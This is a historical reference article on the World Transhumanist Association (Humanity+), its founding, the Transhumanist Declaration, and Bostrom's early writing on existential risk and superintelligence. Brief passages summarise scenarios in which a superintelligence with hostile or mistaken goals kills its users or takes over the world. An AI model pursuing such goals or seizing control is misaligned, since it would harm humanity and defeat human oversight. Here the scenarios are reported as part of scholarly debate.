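# The World Transhumanist Association (Humanity+) and early thinking about existential risk

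## The founding of the association, 1998 to 2001

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which took the name Humanity+ in 2008, is an international organisation that promotes transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in 1998, hoping to make that view respectable in universities. The association matters to the history of thinking about human extinction because its journal published the 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Long before most academics did, the association's members also discussed superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

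### The extropians

Transhumanists had already organised in California. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Max More, who had emigrated there from Britain, with the first definition of "transhumanism" in its modern sense. More's 1990 definition, as he restates it in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, covers philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology, "guided by life-promoting principles and values".

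Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates the institute to 1992, while *The Subculture*, a portrait of the group, dates it to 1990. More and Morrow coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Extropianism, More's version of transhumanism, was initially based on five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last of these meant decentralised, voluntary coordination, and it gave extropianism a libertarian flavour. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found the extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City and described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American.

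The Institute's most influential product was probably its e-mail list, which opened in 1991. Estimates of its size vary widely. The writer Jules Evans, quoted in Roughly Daily's *To be what you want to be*, puts it at about 100 people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote at length on the dangers of machine intelligence. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist James Hughes counts thousands of subscribers to the list and its offshoots over a decade, most of whom never met another extropian. They could both be right if Evans is counting only the regulars and Hughes everyone who ever subscribed. Bostrom recalls the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful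 regulars. He says the quality of the postings varied, but the best were far ahead of anything in print.

### The announcement of February 1998

Bostrom e-mailed his *Announcement* (1998) on 2 February from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, where he was working on his doctorate. The mission statement set the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association would promote research and reasoned debate, publish a journal, organise conferences and make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies involved. Membership would be free. Bostrom most needed volunteers for tasks such as designing a logo, looking after part of the website and setting up discussion archives.

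The mention of risk is notable in a recruiting message, but it is brief. Bostrom presented risk as something the public should know about, and none of the tasks he wanted help with concerned it.

Planning had evidently begun earlier. A draft of the association's FAQ, *Practicalities and the Transhumanist Program*, gives 1997 as the founding year and describes an "umbrella organization" seeking academic acceptance. By the end of February 1998 the association had a working list for volunteers. In *WTA mailing list*, Bostrom (1998) wanted discussion there to be "very practical and action-oriented".

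### How far the founders broke with the extropians

According to Bostrom's *History*, the association was meant to provide a general organisational basis for all transhumanist groups, whatever their politics, and to develop a more mature form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Bostrom, a founder, wrote this account seven years later for the association's own journal, so it needs some checking. The 1998 announcement explicitly confirms the academic ambition but does not mention party politics or cults.

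Much about the extropians could look cultish. *The Subculture* describes a handshake in which members interlaced their fingers and shot their arms towards the sky, events to which some came dressed as space colonists, and new names such as MP-Infinity and Skye D'Aureous. Max More had himself changed his name from Max O'Connor. This may all have been only high spirits, but it would not have helped anyone trying to persuade a philosophy faculty.

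The political contrast is harder to establish. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) argued that transhumanism had generally held to a "militant version" of the libertarianism of affluent, white, male American internet culture, while some people in the WTA were building a broad liberal democratic foundation. More (2002) replied that the essay remained slanted "for obvious purposes" even after Hughes had removed several errors. Hughes was not a neutral observer, since he joined the association because of his conclusions in the essay.

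More's letters from the association's first year lend him some support. In September he circulated a redraft, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), which raised the number of principles from five to seven. In December More (1998) told the list that assenting to those principles made someone an extropian, and that it did not require libertarianism. A person who thought government action was the only feasible remedy for some real and widespread problem could still qualify. But he was answering a subscriber who had always taken extropians to be explicitly libertarian transhumanists, and who noted More's disavowal with "surprise and chagrin". The extropians had earned their libertarian reputation, but More was already backing away from it in the year the association began, so Bostrom's contrast fits the early 1990s better than 1998.

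The association and the Institute were also on friendly terms. Three days after the announcement, Natasha Vita-More, an artist and later the Institute's president, congratulated Bostrom on his new endeavour, and Bostrom (1998) was soon discussing logos with her. His updates to members advertised the Institute's conferences beside the association's own. There was a little friction over who could define "transhumanism". When Bostrom asked how people explained it in conversation, More objected that nobody needed a new definition unless the original had some shortcoming, and Bostrom (1998) answered that he was not proposing to change any definition. The most practical difference between the groups may have been the membership fee. In May 1998 Lewis (1998), a lapsed member of the Institute, asked in *membership?* whether it still charged $45 to join.

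### The first three years

Free membership brought quick growth. The association had 120 members on 29 May 1998 and 275 by 10 October, according to *WTA Update 2* (1998), which Bostrom and Pearce signed. Bostrom (1999) reported 466 members by 20 February 1999 in *WTA Update 3*. These figures count people who had filled in a web form, so they measure interest more than commitment. Bostrom wrote of "huge untapped potential" among members who were eager to contribute but did not know how.

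The first TransVision conference, organised by the Dutch group Transcedo in 1998, dealt largely with practical questions and with what Europe could contribute to transhumanism. Attendees agreed to meet again in Stockholm on 4–6 June 1999, hosted by the Swedish group Aleph. The founders, who wrote that "Transhumanism needs to become utterly mainstream", meanwhile planned a campaign in the press and the universities. They were preparing a FAQ and an anthology that they hoped a major university press would publish. They also advised sympathetic academics that the battle for minds "is won in the coffee rooms", and that merely mentioning the word "transhumanism" often enough could do a lot of good.

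Progress on this was slow. Bostrom (2001), in *WTA Update (27 February 2001)*, reported that a fourth European conference was due in Berlin that June, but that every paper submitted to the journal over the previous year had failed peer review except one, which had recently been accepted. He and Pearce signed as "co-ordinators" of a volunteer network and were looking for one or two people who could spare an hour or two a week for prominent roles. According to Bostrom's *History*, the association stayed loose and informal until he met Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker later in 2001.

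### Pearce's abolitionism and Bostrom's worries

The two founders wanted somewhat different things from technology. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, Pearce argued that biotechnology could and should abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. Drugs would do part of this in the near term, and genetic engineering would do the rest. Pain helps creatures avoid injury, but Pearce argued that other signals could do the same without hurting. Creatures would be motivated by what he calls gradients of bliss, moving from lesser to greater well-being without their well-being ever becoming negative. He calls the positive side of the plan "paradise engineering".

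Bostrom sympathised with this. In his essay *What is Transhumanism?* (1998, slightly revised in 2001), he listed lifelong emotional well-being among the prospects that might become feasible within about seventy years, and credited Pearce with the idea. He also listed the extinction of intelligent life, which has no parallel in Pearce's programme. "The risks are as enormous as the potential benefits," Bostrom wrote. His main example was nanotechnology, the building of machines to atomic precision. He warned that a terrorist group might obtain it before anyone had adequate defences, and that perhaps no adequate defence was possible, because attack might have a built-in advantage. His separate entry on superintelligent machines mentions no danger from them.

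Pearce asked how future minds would feel, while Bostrom also asked whether any would exist. They differed in substance as well as emphasis. Bostrom's *History* labels Pearce's ethics hedonistic utilitarianism, but Pearce defends negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. On that view, it is not obvious that the loss of countless happy future lives is a great evil in itself, so a case against extinction needs other grounds. Bostrom came to define existential risk in terms of that loss of potential. In the postscript he added to the essay in September 2001, he called planning to minimise destructive uses of technology "a central concern". He also admitted a less tangible fear, that people might build a utopia and forget to include the things they care about most.

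### The Transhumanist Declaration

The Transhumanist Declaration covers both suffering and extinction. The *History* names it and the FAQ as the association's two founding documents. The Declaration began as *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), a seven-clause draft that Bostrom circulated on 27 March, thanking thirteen commentators, including Pearce, Sandberg, More and Vita-More.

The seventh clause was the most disputed. The draft stated that most transhumanists believed in individual freedom but that transhumanism itself was "politically neutral". Tom Morrow, More's co-founder at *Extropy*, who posted as T0Morrow (1998), asked whether Bostrom could really defend that, since transhumanists would surely have to condemn a movement that banned scientific research. He suggested that the clause merely withhold support from any particular politician or party. He also suggested that "declaration"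 might be a better title, because the text read more like a statement of policy than of principle. Bostrom (1998) accepted both suggestions the next day but kept the word "neutral", with a remark that most transhumanists believed in the free market. He also added a commitment to the well-being of all sentience, which fits Pearce's outlook closely, though Bostrom did not explain where it came from. A few hours later another subscriber, Crocker (1998), a self-described libertarian, called any profession of political neutrality "at best meaningless, at worst dishonest".

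Bostrom put a version online on 8 April, and in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) he called it the one "that will have to do for now". The appendix to Bostrom's *History*, as the journal first printed it, contains the 2002 text. In March 2009 the board of Humanity+ adopted a much altered text, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which still carries the names of twenty-two original authors. The numbers in the table are clause numbers.

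| Subject | Drafts of March 1998 | 2002 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | (1) Technology will radically change humanity; ageing, limited intellect, suffering and confinement to Earth may all be open to redesign | (1) Same | (1) Similar, in milder terms; (2) human potential is mostly unrealised |
| Research | (2) "Serious effort" to understand what is coming | (2) "Systematic research" | (4) Research, and deliberation on how to reduce risks and speed up beneficial uses |
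| Bans | (3) Openness to technology offers better chances than prohibition | (3) Same | No counterpart |
| Personal freedom | (4) A moral right to extend one's capacities and control over nature | (4) Reproductive capacities added; control over one's own life replaces control over nature | (8) Wide personal choice, with examples from memory aids to cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of revival) |
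| Danger | (5) Extinction through disaster or war would be tragic; so would the loss of benefits through technophobia and needless bans | (5) Same, slightly toned down | (3) Serious risks, some drastic and some subtle; (5) reducing "existential risks" is an urgent priority |
| Debate | (6) Forums for rational debate, and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions | (6) Same | (4) Nearly the same |
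| Whose good counts | (7) Scientific humanism; from 30 March, all sentience | (7) All sentience, with posthumans named | (7) All sentience; (6) also future generations |
| Party politics | (7) "Politically neutral"; from 30 March, also no support for any party, politician or platform | (7) No support for any party, politician or platform | No counterpart |

(A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities far exceed those of present humans.)

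The March 1998 drafts of the Transhumanist Declaration mentioned extinction, but gave it the same weight as the opposite mistake. They said it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless prohibitions, and "also" tragic if intelligent life died out. The clause gave no guidance on how to trade one against the other, and the third clause opposed bans in general. The phrase "existential risks" appears only in the 2009 version, not in the 1998 drafts or the 2002 text. The 2009 version no longer had the clause against prohibition, and it called for risk reduction to be "heavily funded". The same sentence also listed health, the relief of grave suffering and the improvement of human foresight, without ranking these goals.

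The objectors of 1998 largely got their way on party politics. By 2002 the word "neutral" and the remark about the free market had disappeared, leaving only the refusal to back any party, politician or platform. That sentence did more than any other to distinguish the association from libertarian extropianism, although a founder of extropianism had proposed it. The text the board adopted in 2009 replaced it with a clause saying that governments should make policy with respect for individual rights, solidarity with people around the globe and moral responsibility towards future generations.

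## Superintelligence and human extinction in its FAQ and journal, 1998 to 2003

The Transhumanist Declaration mentioned extinction but was too short to explain how it might happen or what anyone could do about it. Bostrom discussed both questions in the association's FAQ and in a paper for its journal.

### The FAQ

The *FAQ* raised the possibility of extinction from the start. A draft of 14 July (Bostrom, 1998) defined transhumanism and listed what new technology might bring, including lifelong happiness, the abolition of disease and synthetic bodies. It added that, "by contrast", intelligent life could go extinct.

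On 4 August, Bostrom (1998) circulated an entry on superintelligence in *FAQ* and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster, perhaps because someone has uploaded it (copied it from a brain onto a computer). Strong superintelligence is also qualitatively smarter. Speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human's, and speeding up a human brain might not make it equivalent to some other possible minds. Bostrom admitted that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

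In the entry, Bostrom called superintelligence the last invention people would ever need to make. He also asked what they could do to make its arrival more likely to benefit humans than to harm them, which he had not asked in his essay of the same year. He had no answer yet, but he listed the people who would have to pool their insights, from neuroscientists to military strategists.

Bostrom (1999) announced the finished FAQ on 20 February in *The FAQ is completed!*. It had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors. Anders Sandberg wrote some of the answers and gave detailed feedback. Bostrom remarked that many of the questions were really objections, and that transhumanists should adopt an opponent's good points instead of evading them.

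The association published version 2.1 of its FAQ in October 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by then at the Singularity Institute, helped edit the whole document and made substantive comments. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, does not identify the passages Yudkowsky influenced, but the answer about building a safe superintelligence cites only one work, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. According to that answer, a superintelligence should have "friendliness to humans as its top goal", and before running it, its builders should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. Because the test is comparative, a dangerous machine could pass it if waiting were more dangerous. The FAQ does not say who would judge the case.

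According to the 2003 text, neither the AI systems of the day nor their near-term successors threatened human existence. It identified two dangers from superintelligence. A machine with goals indifferent or hostile to human welfare could cause extinction, and one that served only its programmers or their employer could restrict the posthuman future to a tiny fraction of humanity. Bostrom put the total probability of existential disaster at at least 20% and called efforts to reduce it "a top priority".

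### The journal and the 2002 paper

The association's journal began as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Its first volume, in 1998, included Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The FAQ later used Moravec's estimate that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second, which he based on the computing needed to reproduce the retina's signal processing. A cruder method, which multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each, 100 firings a second and 10 instructions per signal, gives 10^17. IBM expected its Blue Gene/L computer to reach 2 × 10^14 in 2005, so suitable hardware looked close on either estimate. The FAQ's claims about the software were less certain.

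By 2003 the journal had been renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a title that no longer mentioned transhumanism. Its best-known paper is "Existential Risks" (2002), which Bostrom wrote while he was at Yale. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The institute worked to prepare society for nanotechnology. In the paper, Bostrom praised the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), which had already discussed several of the same dangers, and noted the recent controversy over an article by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Leslie and Joy had both discussed the paper with him or commented on it.

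Bostrom's main contribution was to define existential risks as a separate category. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would harm each person).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

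A disaster is "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, however intolerable it is at the time, so a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count. A "terminal" disaster can leave its victims alive. A life sentence, for example, is terminal for a prisoner because it destroys the life he or she hoped to lead. That is why Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

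Bostrom's third dimension of risk is probability, by which he meant the best estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not be sure.

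People have learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and even wars through repeated experience. Humanity could not learn from its own extinction, so Bostrom argued that it must take precautions before the first such disaster, accepting their real cost while the danger is still hypothetical. He thought that existing institutions and instincts would be poor guides, since they developed in response to other threats. Markets would probably provide too little protection as well, because safety from extinction is a global public good, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. The harm is greater still if future generations count, and how much greater depends on how heavily one discounts their welfare.

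### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes and took some of their names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or on purpose. Bostrom ranked the possible causes roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The possibility that the world is a computer simulation and someone shuts it down came third, followed by badly programmed superintelligence and then an engineered virus. Asteroids and runaway global warming came last.

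In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. They might run out of resources, or a stable world government might halt progress for good. The list of crunches also includes a passage on "dysgenic" pressures, which later drew criticism. In a shriek, a posthuman future arrives but is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, one uploaded mind might improve itself so quickly that it could impose its preferences on everyone else.

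In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable. Bostrom worried most about an evolutionary version. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be rapid. Minds that devoted resources to play and other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to minds that used everything they had to compete. Without nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists would eventually die out, and the winners might not be conscious. A society could tax the winners to protect the hobbyists, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

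Bostrom classified disasters by how they end, so he listed faulty superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. In his example of a bang, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, the machine takes over and pursues its mistaken goals, but some impoverished form of posthumanity remains. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could cause a similar loss even if the machine worked as intended.

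The boundary between bangs and shrieks is unclear. A bang is defined as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, but a superintelligence that outlived its makers would itself be such life. The FAQ also says that posthumans could be wholly artificial. On a strict reading, the giant calculator might count as a shriek.

### The 25% judgement

Bostrom described two ways of estimating the chance of disaster. The direct way is to assign a probability to each kind of failure, then subtract their sum from one to get the chance of success. That requires guessing, for instance, how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against destructive nanobots than to build the nanobots.

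The indirect way starts from general facts about the world. Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, so at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. Robin Hanson named this step the Great Filter. If humanity has not already passed it, it is still ahead, and Bostrom concluded that discovering independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence of safety, because even if disasters sterilised almost every planet like Earth, all observers would live on the exceptions.

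From this mixture Bostrom drew the "subjective opinion" that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He showed no calculation behind the number and set no date by which the disaster would have to happen. A year later, the FAQ gave 20% without explaining the change. Both figures are better evidence of how worried Bostrom was than of how large the risk was. But his recommendations depended little on them, since he thought that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

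### Force, sequence and Maxipok

Bostrom's most contentious recommendation was that states should keep "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, other laboratories are close behind, and a reliable defence is much harder to build. Most countries accept monitoring, but a few refuse. If persuasion failed, he argued, the rest would have to threaten or use force, and should treat pressing ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression. He added that the intervention should be no larger than necessary and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the offending country.

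The conclusion is hard to reject within the example because Bostrom stipulates that inaction would very probably lead to catastrophe. Actual governments would have to act on disputed forecasts, before any visible demonstration of the danger. Bostrom saw that democracies would need public support in advance, but he gave no test for telling a justified strike from a mistaken one.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that researchers should give up work on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because some applications would be too dangerous. The FAQ replied that a worldwide ban was unrealistic, and that attempting one would delay defences and weaken whoever complied. As an alternative to general bans, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, that meant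 promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom's rule of thumb for moral action, Maxipok, is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so the worst case of every action is extinction. Under maximin, people should therefore choose the most pleasant way to spend the time left, and Bostrom observed that everyone should then start partying. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it ranks actions by how likely they are to avoid existential disaster. He offered it only as a first approximation, since people have other moral aims too.

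### Whether to hurry

Bostrom wanted to speed up several technologies, including superintelligence. He wrote in 2002 that its dangers were ones people would "have to face at some point no matter what". If it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which destructive nanobots existed without a defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading much easier, and uploading might turn out to be the better route to superintelligence.

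This argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If a delay gave researchers time to learn how to give a machine the right goals, haste would have a drawback that Bostrom left out. He knew that the goals mattered, and in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called it crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations, because it might become unstoppable.

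The FAQ gives another reason to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day, so it states that delaying life-extension technology by a week "equals one million avoidable premature deaths". This conflicts with the FAQ's concern about extinction, and the two can be compared with some arithmetic (this reference's own, not Bostrom's). Seven days of deaths come to 1.05 million, or about 0.017% of a world population of 6.3 billion. A week's delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.017 percentage points. A year's delay would need a cut of about 0.87 points. The calculation assumes that the technology would have saved everyone who died during the delay, that extinction would kill everyone, and that only existing people count, all of them equally. The first assumption favours haste, since anti-ageing medicine would not prevent every death.

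In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. By that count, extinction is far worse than delay, even though stars that could support huge populations burn unused during a delay. The future could last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would remove only a small part of it, while extinction would remove nearly all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, a week's delay is justified if it cuts the risk by roughly two billionths of a percentage point, millions of times less than the cut required when only existing people count.

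Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the interests of people alive now. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumed that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everybody at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people could expect only 60 years with superintelligence, the limit would be about 33%.

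That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also modelled a risk that falls as safety research advances, which fills the gap in his 2002 argument. In this model, when the initial risk is low, it is mostly best to launch as soon as possible. When the risk is higher, it is better to wait, but typically for less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research advances very fast and hardly worthwhile if it advances very slowly. For many settings of the model, he recommended moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

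In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early to protect humanity's long-term future from other technologies. In 2026 he still wanted it fairly soon, but to save living people from ageing and disease. According to an opening note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to examine timing from the standpoint of existential risk too, but left this for future work that "might never get done". In a reply to readers, apparently also his, he declined to endorse as correct the view that only existing people count. His 2002 paper had already left open whether a desirable future has to include most people then alive, and he wrote there that if it does, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk.

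### The objection that Bostrom is too cautious

Some transhumanists thought Bostrom far too worried. A 2015 post on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". IEET also published the post, which was apparently by the sociologist Steve Fuller, who defends the same attitude to risk in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*. Fuller complains that Bostrom treats risk as a threat when he should be "proactionary", Max More's word for embracing it as an opportunity. He thinks the loss of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the loss of all of it, and admires the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn for considering what survivors might make of such a catastrophe. People who design for a disaster as though it had already happened may also produce something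 useful in peacetime, as the US Defense Department did with the internet.

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains most of a reply. Kahn's disasters, unlike extinction, leave survivors who can adapt and rebuild, so Bostrom would class them as endurable unless civilisation never recovered. He also counted permanent technological arrest as an existential disaster, and wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding such disasters would be nil, so he was not recommending that people stand still. He later made global security a condition of the transhumanist project, because humans cannot become posthuman if they are extinct.

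Fuller's argument about values is stronger. People often come to want the world that new technology gives them, so a later generation may welcome a change that an earlier one would have considered ruinous. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He relied on the hope that some futures would count as shrieks on most reasonable views. That helps to classify a future ruled by a tyrant or a badly flawed machine, but it helps much less with a posthuman society that is strange to us and whose members are content.

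## Growth, political division and the move of risk research to new institutes, 2001 to 2008

The association became better organised after Bostrom's 2001 meeting with Hughes and Walker, the editor of its journal. Hughes became secretary. According to Bostrom's *History*, the association soon adopted a constitution, incorporated as a non-profit and began building a network of local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The World Transhumanist Association's *transhumanism biopolitics* (2005), a set of slides, also lists 30 chapters.

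Volunteers did nearly all the work. Hughes became the first executive director in the spring of 2004. He drew no salary and also held a paid job, ran a second non-profit and produced a radio show. When he stepped down in November 2006, the association had about 3,800 active members, twice as many as when he started, and had hired its first employee.

### What the members believed

Hughes surveyed the members three times. He dates the second survey to 2005 but gives both 2003 and 2004 for the first. More than 1,100 people answered these two surveys, over a third of 3,000 members, though some people probably answered twice. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*, Hughes (2007) noted that 45% of respondents lived in the United States, about the same share as in the membership. This suggests that the respondents reflected the membership's geography, but they may not have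 reflected its opinions, because keen members were presumably more likely to reply.

The table groups the political labels that members chose for themselves, mostly as Hughes (2006) does in *Politics of the WTA*. The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Politics | First survey | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including European liberals and anarcho-capitalists | 23% | 22% |
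| Socialist, including left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, green, social democrat, US-style liberal or radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative, Christian Democrat or far right | 4% | 2% |
| A future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes posted these figures to the extropians' e-mail list in January 2006 to rebut the charge that the association was socialist, pointing out that the whole left, from US liberals to communists, made up less than 40% of the members. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) wrote of a "left-leaning majority" that had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in all three surveys. In the first two surveys, however, the left had only a plurality and led by less than two to one, at 35% to 27% and 38% to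 24%. The 2007 survey may have shown a wider gap.

In *Humanity*, a feature for the magazine *Utne*, Alyssa Ford (2005) thought the association had veered further left since Hughes took over. If it had, the change was mostly among the leaders, since the members' politics hardly changed between the two surveys.

Members agreed much more about technology. In 2005, 95% believed that people have a right to use it to extend their capacities, 94% preferred openness over bans, and 78% would consider uploading if it were the only way to remain a conscious person. None of the ten statements with the most support concerned extinction. This is weak evidence that members were indifferent to it, because Hughes wanted statements that would distinguish transhumanists from other people, and almost everyone opposes extinction.

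In the 2007 survey, almost a third of respondents predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could coexist in one society. The critic Jesse Reynolds (2008) reported both figures in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* but did not give the number of respondents. He concluded that a large minority was happy to promote technologies that it expected to have dramatic and bad results.

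Reynolds probably read too much into the first answer. "Cataclysmic" may have meant only sudden and total, as in the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people start to improve themselves rapidly and human-directed history ends. He also assumed that everyone who did not expect coexistence expected conflict, though some may not have known. Still, it is striking that fewer than half of the respondents were willing to say that the beings they hoped to become could live peacefully with everyone else.

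### Technoprogressives and libertarians

In the book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes set out a politics that he first called democratic transhumanism and later preferred to call "technoprogressive". Like the libertarians, he believed people have a right to control their own bodies. He also wanted governments to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, for example through universal health care. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, published by IEET, he complained that libertarian transhumanists had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals", and so had little to offer people who worried about unequal access or unsafe products.

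Hughes also wanted to win over the left. He told Ford that radicals had treated science as an ally of democracy from the eighteenth century until the Second World War. After the gas chambers and the atomic bomb, he said, a "pastoral" left became prominent that was comfortable with transforming life through yoga or organic gardening but not through machines. Hughes thought that biopolitics, the dispute over altering human beings, was becoming a new dimension of politics alongside the economic and cultural ones. In IEET's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he traced the dispute to a disagreement about who has rights. Transhumanists grant rights to all intelligent persons, who might include great apes or machines, while their opponents grant them only to humans.

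Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science journalist, called Hughes's book interesting but "wrongheaded" in *Trans-Human Expressway*, an article for Reason. He argued that Hughes trusted majorities too much. Liberal democracies began by keeping questions about life's ultimate meaning out of politics, and Bailey thought that technologies of birth and death should be kept out too. In his view, people should not get to vote on whom their neighbours sleep with or what their neighbours read. He observed that the social democracies Hughes admired were the ones banning research into such technologies. Germany, Austria and Norway, for instance, prohibited the creation of human embryonic stem cell lines. Hughes also wanted the United Nations to have a standing army and the power to tax, though it had just voted for a resolution against some forms of human cloning. Bailey added that elected representatives,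 not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans.

Bailey's examples are awkward for Hughes, who needed democracies to permit enhancement before they could distribute it. But Bailey's argument only covers choices that mainly affect the person making them. A self-replicating weapon or a hostile superintelligence would threaten everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. Hughes wanted his expanded United Nations partly to control the health and environmental risks of new technology, and Bostrom had already described safety from extinction as a public good that markets would undersupply. A transhumanist could consistently agree with Bailey on cloning and with Hughes on nanotechnology.

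### Quarrels on the board

The journalist William Saletan reported in *Slate* in June 2006 that a struggle between the libertarian right and the liberal left had broken out in the association in 2004. The struggle produced a centre-left position that continued to divide people while Hughes was director. In January, Hughes, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, had called the idea that the association was socialist "simply incomprehensible". He noted that Max More and Natasha Vita-More were its honorary vice-chairs and that the Extropy Institute was an affiliate.

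The Institute closed later in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete. Hughes later wrote that the extropians dwindled and "eventually folded into Humanity+", a description best taken loosely. Their e-mail list survived, and *MEDIA* (2007), an announcement of the association's next conference, was posted there.

Hughes resigned as executive director that November, and the vice-chair, Giulio Prisco, succeeded him. The blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006) reproduces both men's statements. Hughes gave his work at IEET as his main reason for leaving, though he also mentioned "tumultuous arguments" on the board without explaining them. He planned to stay on as secretary, so he does not appear to have been forced out. He listed many things he had not found time for, including fundraising and a better website. Prisco promised more attention to "clever marketing", saying that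 rational arguments alone do not sell, and hoped that transhumanists could treat politics more like engineering. Neither man mentioned research on existential risk among his plans.

### Fukuyama and equal rights

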